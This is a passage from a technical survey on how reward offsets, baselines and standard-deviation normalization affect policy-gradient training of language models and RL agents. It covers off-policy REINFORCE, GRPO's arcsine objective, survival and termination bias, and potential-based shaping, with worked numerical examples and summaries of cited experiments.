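Averaged over four competition sets, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts was 50.0% at λ = 0, 53.7% at λ = −0.3 and 51.2% at λ = 0.3. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by no more than about one point. This is weak evidence for the path-changing view, which would predict a difference in the variety of solutions. The share was 47.9% at λ = 0.5 and 49.4% at λ = 0.7, an uneven pattern that suggests considerable noise between runs, and ordinary GRPO without any strategies reached 52.0%.

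### When another policy generates the samples

The baseline proof requires samples from the current policy, but *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes some mismatch between the sampling policy and the trained one as inevitable in practical systems.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse the simplest update, which makes no correction for the mismatch. If μ is the policy that generated the samples (the sampler) and c is the baseline, the expected update is

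E_μ[ (R(y) − c) ∇ log π(y) ]

The baseline contributes −c Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y) to the expected gradient, which equals −c Σ (μ(y)/π(y)) ∇π(y). When the sampler μ and the policy π are the same, the ratio is 1 and the sum is zero, as in the original proof. Otherwise the term is generally nonzero. Le Roux and colleagues show that it acts like a KL term between the sampler and the policy. A negative c pulls the policy towards the sampler, and a positive c pushes it away.

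The policy from the previous section answers correctly 20% of the time, and its ∇ log π is 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. Suppose the samples come from an older version that was correct 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update is 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which makes correct answers more likely. With rewards of 2 and 1, it is 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.02, which makes them less likely. Adding 1 to every reward would not change the expected update on-policy, but here it pulls the policy towards the older version. If the sampler never changes, the policy approaches 100% correct with rewards of 1 and 0, and settles at 18% with rewards of 2 and 1.

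With rewards of 1 and −1, off-policy training keeps lowering the probability of each wrong response in the data, and the objective can grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. On-policy training avoids this because the policy stops sampling responses that have become unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues used the uncorrected update to train Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs did not contain a readable answer.

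A baseline of −1 would prevent the collapse by giving wrong responses a weight of zero, but the model could then learn nothing from them. TOPR instead multiplies the weight of each wrong response by π/μ, capped at 1, so that the weight shrinks as the response becomes unlikely. Correct responses keep their full weight.

Even with this correction, the baseline determines how much correct and wrong answers count. If a fraction p of the responses is correct, the effective share of correct answers is

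p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

Using the mean reward as the baseline always makes this share 50%. TOPR was most accurate on GSM8K when the effective share was 10% to 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the responses in the data were correct, and its accuracy fell markedly once the effective share passed 50%. The best range on MATH was similar. When half the responses are correct, an effective share of 10% to 20% corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, well above the mean reward of 0.

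### Later work on asymmetric baselines

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite, a baseline below the sampler's mean reward. It derives a formula for the policy that the uncorrected update converges to if the sampler stays fixed. To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has two correct responses, which the sampler produces 30% and 20% of the time, and one wrong response, which it produces the other 50%. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the sampler's mean reward is 0.5.

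| Baseline | First correct response | Second correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last three policies are all perfectly accurate, but they differ in how many ways of answering they retain. Losing a response matters more when rewards are graded, because the remaining response may not be the best and the policy can't sample the lost one in later rounds. Arnal and colleagues prove that with a baseline below the sampler's mean, each round of training to convergence gives an expected reward at least as high as before. That guarantee fails when the baseline is at or above the mean, while a very low baseline is safe but makes training slow. Their training runs with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported choosing a low baseline.

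The two recommendations are probably compatible, because the best baseline depends on the rest of the algorithm. TOPR reduces the weight of wrong responses as they become unlikely, so it can safely emphasize them. The uncorrected update does not, so it has to limit their influence through the baseline.

Under the weights in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the mean baseline gives correct and wrong answers a total weight of 0.16 each on a prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 slightly raises the weight on correct answers, to 0.18, and halves the weight against wrong answers, to 0.08.

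*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that imitates the older policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a reason to lower it. Their setting includes a KL penalty, and the group mean of the penalized reward is the baseline at which training can settle on the best policy. Their guarantee for this baseline requires data that represent every policy under consideration. With a slightly lower baseline, the data only need to represent the policy that training aims to match, because the imitation term discourages responses that the data contain little information about. In their analysis, the shift shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so it is a precaution against limited data and does not support a large permanent offset.

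The experimental evidence is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the method of Arnal and colleagues with GRPO in off-policy training. Their method averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. Their method scored higher on four of the benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 79.2 against 70.2. GRPO scored 1.1 to 4.5 points higher on AMC and both AIME competition sets. The two methods differ in more than their baselines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the baseline's effect.

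Samples can also be off-policy by design. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then makes all of those outputs less likely in the main model. Subtracting the mean reward of these samples would give those with above-average rewards a positive advantage, so training would make some undesirable outputs more likely.

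### Dropping groups with identical rewards

Even with on-policy samples, a group mean can be misleading among only the groups that produce an update. Many training recipes discard the other groups, whose responses are all correct or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the advantages in the remaining groups with the reward minus the policy's true success rate on the prompt.

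On hard prompts, which the policy solves less than half the time, the remaining groups contain more correct answers than is typical, so their mean reward is too high and their advantages are too low on average. The opposite happens on easy prompts.

For example, with a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, all eight responses are wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the other 57% of groups, the average success rate is 0.1 / 0.57, or 17.6%. In these groups, a correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the true value of 0.9, and a wrong response gets −0.17 instead of −0.1. On a prompt with a success rate of 90%, correct responses get +0.17 instead of +0.1, and wrong ones get −0.79 instead of −0.9.

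The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the reward gradient, so removing them leaves its sum unchanged. These figures therefore don't show that filtering makes the policy neglect hard prompts. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the group mean is unbiased before filtering. The shortfall for correct answers on hard prompts comes almost entirely from including a response's own reward in the mean, which only shortens the expected gradient, as the previous section showed. But filtering changes the balance between prompts if the code keeps resampling a prompt until it gets a mixed group. In the example, that would give the hard prompt about 1.8 times its normal weight.

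Yang and colleagues also propose a correction that gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, and they report better results with it on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may come from the greater emphasis on hard prompts, whether or not the bias did any harm.

### Offsets in value-based learning

Methods such as Q-learning, which usually choose the action with the highest estimated value, have no baseline to cancel a reward offset. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that an offset in these methods acts like a change in the initial value estimates. In a task that never ends, an offset of b raises all true values by b/(1 − γ), but a new network still starts with estimates near zero.

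An offset of −0.1 lowers every true value by 10 when γ = 0.99. The estimates for actions the agent has tried fall towards these lower values, while those for untried actions stay near zero and so look better, which leads the agent to explore. An offset of +0.1 makes untried actions look worse, so the agent repeats actions it has already tried. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a negative offset helped Q-learning find the goal faster than a standard exploration bonus for rarely visited states. Sun and colleagues recommend positive offsets for learning from a fixed dataset, where the agent cannot test whether an untried action is as good as its estimate.

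## The case that they change the objective

If an adjustment changes the objective, even perfect training ends at a different policy. More samples and smaller steps won't correct this, as they would if the adjustment only added noise or slowed training down. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as GRPO does, is the clearest candidate for an adjustment that changes the objective.

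### From success rate to arcsine

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and let p again be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. Without the division, the expected update for that prompt is ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. With the division and very large groups, the update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), as shown earlier.

That expression is the gradient of another quantity, 2 arcsin(√p). Its derivative with respect to p is

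2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

and the chain rule then gives

∇[2 arcsin(√p)] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

So the objective without the division is the mean of p over all prompts, while GRPO's objective is the mean of 2 arcsin(√p). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight partial progress differently. When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, a small gain in a prompt's success rate p has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Going from 98% to 99% on one prompt then counts as much as going from 50% to 54.2% on another.

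Real groups are small, which weakens the effect a good deal. Bay and Yearick prove an exact result for a group of G responses of which k are correct:

update = σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the correct responses, s₋ is the same average over the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ.

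On average, s₊ − s₋ equals ∇p / (p(1 − p)). The weight on ∇p is therefore the expected value of σ divided by p(1 − p), counting σ as zero when all the responses get the same reward.

| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Relative to 0.5 | Weight, groups of eight | Relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 10.05 | 5.03 | 2.61 | 1.41 |

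The weights at success rates of 0.1 and 0.01 are the same as at 0.9 and 0.99. At a success rate of 0.99, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer, and the other groups contribute nothing. The groups with a wrong answer have a standard deviation of at least 0.33, while the true value is 0.10, so dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them much less than the formula for large groups predicts.

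Bay and Yearick also give an approximation, which multiplies the large-group weight by 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). It works well for prompts of medium difficulty but gives a negative weight at p = 0.99 with groups of eight, so the table uses the exact sum.

The weight approaches √(G − 1) as p approaches 0 or 1, which is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.94 for groups of 64. Enlarging the groups to reduce noise therefore also shifts the objective towards very easy and very hard prompts.

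### Difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues called this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" when they proposed Dr. GRPO in March 2025. They pointed out that reinforcement learning code usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch instead. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reweighting, because Dr. GRPO also drops length normalization, which they blame for long wrong answers.

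Dividing by the standard deviation σ of a group's rewards gives more relative weight to prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves, but evenly split groups still produce the largest updates. With the division, the multiplier on the update is σ, which is 0.33 for a group with one correct response in eight and 0.5 for a group with four, so the first is 66% as large as the second. Without the division, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25, and the ratio is 44%.

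Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift on real data from Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They calculated how much of the total update would come from prompts the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, the division raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from prompts solved 40% to 60% of the time falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

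They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with groups of eight and starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Extreme prompts supplied 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it. By the end, the quarter of prompts that started hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

The second comparison probably overstates the effect of reweighting. Since σ never exceeds 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles the update from every mixed group, so GRPO also takes larger steps at equal learning rates. Each simulated prompt also had its own single parameter, so improving on one prompt could not worsen performance on another.

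### The adaptive-step defence

Ge and colleagues interpret the same division as a sensible choice of step size. A standard rule makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and a prompt's reward variance limits its curvature.

They assume a log-linear policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most 4X²V at the current parameters, where V is the reward variance p(1 − p) and X is a bound on the size of the features.

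A step has to be safe along its whole length, and the variance V can rise on the way, so that bound alone doesn't justify dividing by the variance. Within a distance of √V/X from the current parameters, their bound on the curvature is 2.5X²√V. A safe step is therefore proportional to 1/√V, which is the scaling GRPO uses.

Ge and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes that prompts don't interfere with each other, which they formalize as orthogonal features. They checked this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training on GSM8K but became less so later. They also compared reward variance with an estimate of curvature based on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. The correlation was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training and close to zero at different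 points.

Group-level division did best at this size, as already reported. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Division | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| By batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the comparison did not favour GRPO.

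The tie at 7 billion parameters came from an experiment in which the model could already solve 68% of its training problems. When the training problems were harder, group-level division scored about 2 points higher than batch-level division and 6 points higher than no division on AMC, a competition benchmark, but each method had only one seed.

### When prompts compete

"Adaptive step size" and "changed objective" describe the same expected update, so measuring a single step can't distinguish them. They differ in where training should stop. A step-size rule for the mean success rate should stop where the gradients of each prompt's success rate, p, sum to zero, whereas GRPO stops where the weighted gradients do. If prompts never interfere with each other, both can continue until the policy solves every prompt.

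The two stopping points can differ when prompts compete. Suppose the same question appears many times in the training data with inconsistent reference answers: A in 40% of the copies, B in 30% and C in 30%. The policy sees the same text each time, so it has to choose one set of probabilities for all of them. Always answering A gives the highest average reward, 0.40. With exact division, training instead settles on answering A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, because the weighted gradients balance there:

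0.4 / √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.3 / √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1

The average reward is then 0.38. The division has made the policy hedge, and a smaller learning rate would not change that.

With groups of eight, the weights differ by a factor of at most 1.43. That is too little to make hedging worthwhile in this example, so the best policy is again to always answer A. More generally, training with groups of this size can favour a trade that lowers average success only if it loses less than 1.43 points for each point gained. For 0/1 rewards and small groups, the objective does change, but the change matters mainly when the gains and losses are nearly equal.

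Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the adaptive step and restores the original objective. It selects each prompt with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of mean success, and the convergence proof no longer has to assume that prompts are orthogonal.

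In the experiment where the model started at 68%, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary GRPO and 86.1% without division. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points. Ge and colleagues attribute IS-GRPO's lead to the fact that it also stops selecting prompts the model has solved, which leaves more useful prompts in each batch. The lead therefore may not be evidence against the arcsine objective. A cleaner test would be to train on prompts with a known conflict, like the inconsistent answers above, and check where the policy settles.

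### Why the ablations disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions about the division. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt. Their easy dataset had 5,000 problems from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and their hard dataset had 5,000 from DeepMath.

| Study | Setting | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
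| Ge and colleagues | 1.5B, GSM8K | Group, batch or no division | Group |
| Ge and colleagues | 7B, mostly solved problems | Group, batch or no division | No clear difference |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Easy data | Batch or no division | No division |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Hard data | Batch or no division | No clear difference |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Easy and hard data | Group or batch division, with the group mean as baseline | Batch |

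The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The finding that division hurts on easy data concerns batch-level division, which uses the same divisor for every prompt in the batch and so cannot cause difficulty bias. The harm probably comes from larger update steps instead. As the model learns to solve easy problems, nearly all rewards become 1 and the batch standard deviation shrinks. It falls from 0.50 when half the answers are correct to 0.22 when 95% are, so division makes advantages 2.3 times larger just as the model needs smaller corrections. The Adam optimizer does not fully cancel a scale factor that changes during training. On hard data, the standard deviation stayed high and dividing by it made little difference.

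The two studies conflict on group and batch divisors, since both used grade-school problems and reached opposite results. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the batch divisor's success to smaller updates. The batch standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so it is usually larger than the group one. If they are right, group-level division with a lower learning rate might have done equally well, but they used only one learning rate. Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates and found a similar ordering when each method had its own best rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues also present their evidence as smoothed training curves with shading that shows fluctuation within a run, so it is hard to compare the gaps between methods with the variation between seeds.

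The best available explanation, from Ge and colleagues, is that the group divisor helps when many unsolved prompts remain and their success rates differ. The accuracy gap that opened midway through their training runs was largest on the harder problems. That fits the adaptive-step reading, but giving hard prompts more weight would produce the same pattern, so the accuracy gains don't show which reading is right.

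### Graded rewards

With 0/1 rewards, the success rate determines the standard deviation, so the update divided by the standard deviation is the gradient of a definite objective. With graded rewards, policies with the same average reward can have different standard deviations. A policy that always earns 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0, while one that earns 0 or 1 equally often has a standard deviation of 0.5. The divided update is then generally not the gradient of any function of the policy, so training may have no single objective.

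The division also discards the size of the differences within a group. It turns rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 into the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the small differences come from a judge's inconsistency, training will respond to that noise as strongly as to a large difference in quality.

This can reverse a preference even on a single prompt. Suppose response A always scores 0.5, while response B scores 0.6 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. A has the higher average score, 0.50 against 0.48. The table shows the advantage of a single B in a group with seven As.

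| Score of B | Chance | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | +0.09 | +2.65 |
| 0 | 20% | −0.44 | −2.65 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +1.59 |

The division makes a small win count as much as a large loss, so B becomes more likely despite its lower average reward. A policy that always answers A would therefore be unstable, and lowering the learning rate would not change that.

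*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* avoids the problem by multiplying by a constant instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper scores writing and instruction-following from 0 to 1, combining a list of criteria for each prompt, an overall judgement and automatic checks of explicit requirements. A response's advantage is six times the difference between its reward and the group mean. The top response therefore gets an advantage of 0.3 in the group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and 3 in the group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would give both 1.22.

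The paper also notes that responses to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training progresses. Dividing by the group standard deviation would then amplify the remaining differences more and more while they become harder to judge reliably.

### Rewards that depend on the group

The most direct evidence that division can change the objective comes from rewards for diversity. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, a 9-billion-parameter model answered prompts with one of four letters. The letters had base rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses in its group that differed from it. Because each answer was a single letter, the researchers could read the policy's exact probabilities from the model.

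Subtracting the group mean already changes the objective here. A response that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, which raises the mean that the code subtracts from that response's reward. The mix that maximizes the group's total reward gives the four letters about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, but GRPO with groups of four keeps only the best two.

The division then moves the balance between those two, as an earlier section noted. The table of possible mixed groups shows why.

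| Best letter / second letter | Reward of best | Reward of second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 2.00 | 0.83 | +1.17 |
| 2 / 2 | 1.67 | 1.17 | +0.50 |
| 3 / 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | −0.17 |

Only the last kind of group favours the second letter, and only by a small margin. Let x be the probability of the best letter divided by that of the second. Weighting each group by how often it occurs, the updates without division cancel when

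14 + 12x − 2x² = 0

which gives x = 7, or 87.5% for the best letter. The division removes the size of the gap and keeps only its sign, so the last row has much more influence. The condition becomes

√3 + 3x − √3x² = 0

which gives x ≈ 2.19, or 68.6%, within a point of where the trained model settled.

The shift varies irregularly with group size. With groups of eight, the calculation predicts a move from 79.2% to 71.3%, and the trained model reached 71.7%. With groups of six, the predicted change is only 0.1 points. An adaptive step size would change how quickly training reaches the balance point, but not where that point is. The agreement between the calculation and the trained model therefore supports the view that the objective itself changes for this kind of reward.

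In this example, the division moves the policy closer to the intended mix, but it doesn't do so reliably. The same study trained the model to reproduce how people in different countries answered survey questions, and measured the squared error between the model's answer probabilities and the real ones. The untrained model's error was 0.197. With groups of four responses, GRPO reduced the error to 0.181 without division but increased it to 0.207 with division. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced it to 0.074.

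## When the episode can end: offsets, length limits and early stopping

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length or never end. But it can change which policy is best if the policy has some control over when the episode ends, as in many tasks. For example, a robot can fall over, an agent can give up, and a language model can stop writing.

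### How a per-step offset changes the ranking

If we add c to the reward at every step, an episode of T steps has a return of R + cT, where R is the original return. The objective becomes

J(π) + c · E[T]

so training now also pays the policy c for every step it adds to the average episode. Take three policies. A reaches the goal in 5 steps and earns 1. B wanders until a 20-step limit and earns nothing. C quits after one step and also earns nothing.

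| Policy | Steps | Return, c = 0 | Return, c = +0.1 | Return, c = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reaches the goal | 5 | **1.0** | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B, wanders | 20 | 0 | **2.0** | −6.0 |
| C, quits | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | **−0.3** |

A is best only while c is between −0.25 and about 0.067. The upper bound shrinks as the time limit grows. If B could wander for 200 steps, an offset of 0.006 would be enough to make wandering better than reaching the goal. Survival bias is a bias toward long episodes caused by positive rewards at each step, as with B. The opposite bias, as with C, is called termination bias.

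Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. If a group contains one episode from each policy and c = 0.1, the mean return is 1.2 and the advantages are +0.3 for A, +0.8 for B and −1.1 for C. Subtracting the group mean removes only what the episodes have in common, and the offset added four times as much to B's return as to A's.

A small negative offset is often deliberate, because it favours short routes to the goal over long ones. But its effect depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose A's route reaches the goal with probability q and takes five steps whether or not it succeeds. With c = −0.1, its average return is q − 0.5, compared with −0.1 for quitting at once, so attempting the route gives a higher return only if q is above 0.4. An offset that is harmless for a trained policy can therefore make quitting the best choice for an untrained one, which then collects no further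 experience of the task.

### Evidence from imitation learning

Some of the clearest experiments come from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. In the adversarial version, a classifier called the discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward depends on D, the probability the discriminator assigns to an action being the expert's. Two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so an action that looks more like the expert's earns more under either formula. But an action that the discriminator can't classify, with D = 0.5, earns +0.69 under the first and −0.69 under the second.

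Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that such formulas contain an implicit bias that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The bias arises because the agent receives zero reward after the episode ends, which is worse than a stream of positive rewards but better than a stream of negative ones. To correct this, they treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and learn a reward for being there.

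Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how strong survival bias can be. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish the episode and receive 1, or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever. Looping has the higher discounted return whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, its return is about 50 times that of finishing.

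They then trained agents in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, failure can also end the episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, falling into lava ends the episode. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 episodes for each of three seeds.

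| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

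With positive rewards, the agents failed almost everywhere, and their episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks. The constant negative reward is just as revealing. It contains no information about the expert, yet it was enough to solve Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, the same reward led agents to the nearest door, which would be the red one about a quarter of the time. (Jena and colleagues give the success rate there as 0.25 in their text and 0.38 in their results table.)

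The evidence for termination bias under the ordinary negative reward is weaker. In the tasks with wrong endings, agents trained with it had shorter episodes and lower success rates than those trained with the neutral reward, as the theory predicts. But the gaps are between 0.04 and 0.12, with only three seeds. The comparison with Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is also indirect, because Jena and colleagues tested their own on-policy version of an off-policy method. They plausibly attribute its low scores to the reward for being in the absorbing state, which is the same whether the agent got there by succeeding or by entering lava.

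The neutral reward also has limits. It is zero at D = 0.5, but if the discriminator easily recognizes the agent, D might be 0.2, which gives a reward of −1.39 per step. The argument that looping no longer gains reward assumes that one right action undoes one wrong action. If undoing it takes two right actions, each loop yields a positive total reward and survival bias returns.

### Rewards learned from preferences

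Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar problem, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. In the usual method, a person compares two segments of behaviour of equal length, and training adjusts the reward function until the preferred segment tends to have the higher total reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the preferences can't determine the constant. If episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable.

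Knox and colleagues predict the direction of the bias by looking at loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total under the learned reward, the best undiscounted policy repeats it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy ends the episode.

They tested this with simulated preferences in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. In each run they compared two ways of using the learned function. One treated it as a reward and planned ahead. The other took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that adding a constant to the function can't change. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them. In the other two, both were close to optimal.

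A partial remedy is to include comparisons in which a segment continues past the end of the episode into an absorbing state, where every step has zero reward. This gives the learned reward a fixed zero point. In these experiments, the highest score in each state should have been zero, and the remedy moved it closer to zero but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that arbitrary biases towards or against ending the episode are still frequent. They also suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from preferences often force every episode to have the same length.

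### Making the end of an episode neutral

Algorithms that learn a value function usually set the value after termination to zero in their code. The usual target for the value of a state is r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but if the next state ends the episode, the target is just r. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argues that zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero. The choice of terminal value matters most in robotics, where engineers often stop an episode for safety and the ending is not really part of the task.

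Kobayashi added offsets that made the rewards in a simulated task either all positive or all negative, and trained 12 models in each condition. When the agent had to balance a double pendulum, an algorithm based on PPO reached an average return of 5,501 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. A second algorithm, based on soft actor-critic, reached 8,662 and 36. The low scores barely varied between seeds, which suggests that the agents had all learned to drop the pendulum immediately.

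Kobayashi's method deliberately underestimates the value after an episode ends. With negative rewards, it raised the two scores to 6,020 and 8,132. The method also discourages successful endings. Kobayashi accepts this drawback because an agent that keeps exploring after a success does less harm than one that keeps repeating a failure.

Potential-based reward shaping, a standard way to guide an agent without changing its goal, runs into the same difficulty. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of n steps, the potentials in between cancel. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the resulting return, which they credit to Grzes:

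G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In a task that does end, this term depends on where and when the policy stops.

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 2 in the room next to the goal and 0 everywhere else, including the start and the goal. If B is in that room when time runs out, its return rises from 0 to 2, while A's stays at 1. Counting the potential of every final state as zero restores the guarantee, because B then loses the 2 on its last step.

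A per-step offset is a special case of shaping. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), each step earns c extra. Setting the final potential to zero adds a reward of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends, which is the discounted value of collecting c on every step forever. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this final reward is 10. Every episode then gains the same discounted total from these additions, however long it lasts.

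Cipollone and colleagues nevertheless keep nonzero potentials on final states. In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, setting them to zero gives every failed episode from the same start the same return, so the agent gets no lasting encouragement to explore in the right direction. They accept that keeping the potentials biases the exploring policy, and they use its experience to train a second policy on the original reward.

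### When this applies to language models

For a language model that gets one undiscounted reward per response, an offset doesn't favour any response length. It does affect which lengths are favoured if it is added at every token or turn, or if the code discounts rewards.

| Where the constant enters | Amount it adds to the return |
|---|---|
| Once per response, no discounting | c |
| Once per response, discount γ, T tokens | cγᵀ⁻¹ |
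| At every token, T tokens | cT |
| At every turn, K turns | cK |

Even small per-token constants matter because responses are long. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.001 per token, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens has a return of 1 − 3 = −2, while a wrong answer of 500 tokens has a return of −0.5.

Discounting can make the return depend on response length even when the only reward comes at the end. If γ = 0.999, a correct response has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 100, rewards of 1 and 0 give returns of 0.37 and 0. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the returns to 0.74 and 0.91, so the wrong response now has the higher return. With rewards of 1 and −1, the correct response has the higher return, but longer wrong responses get less negative returns than shorter ones.

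A conversation can be treated as one long episode or as a series of separate decisions, one per reply. Knox and colleagues note that chat assistants such as ChatGPT were trained the second way. The arbitrary constant in a reward model is then harmless. If developers instead added up the same model's scores over a whole conversation, the constant would affect how long the policy learned to keep talking. A reward model that averaged +2 per reply would encourage long conversations and one that averaged −2 would encourage short ones, even if the two ranked every pair of replies identically.

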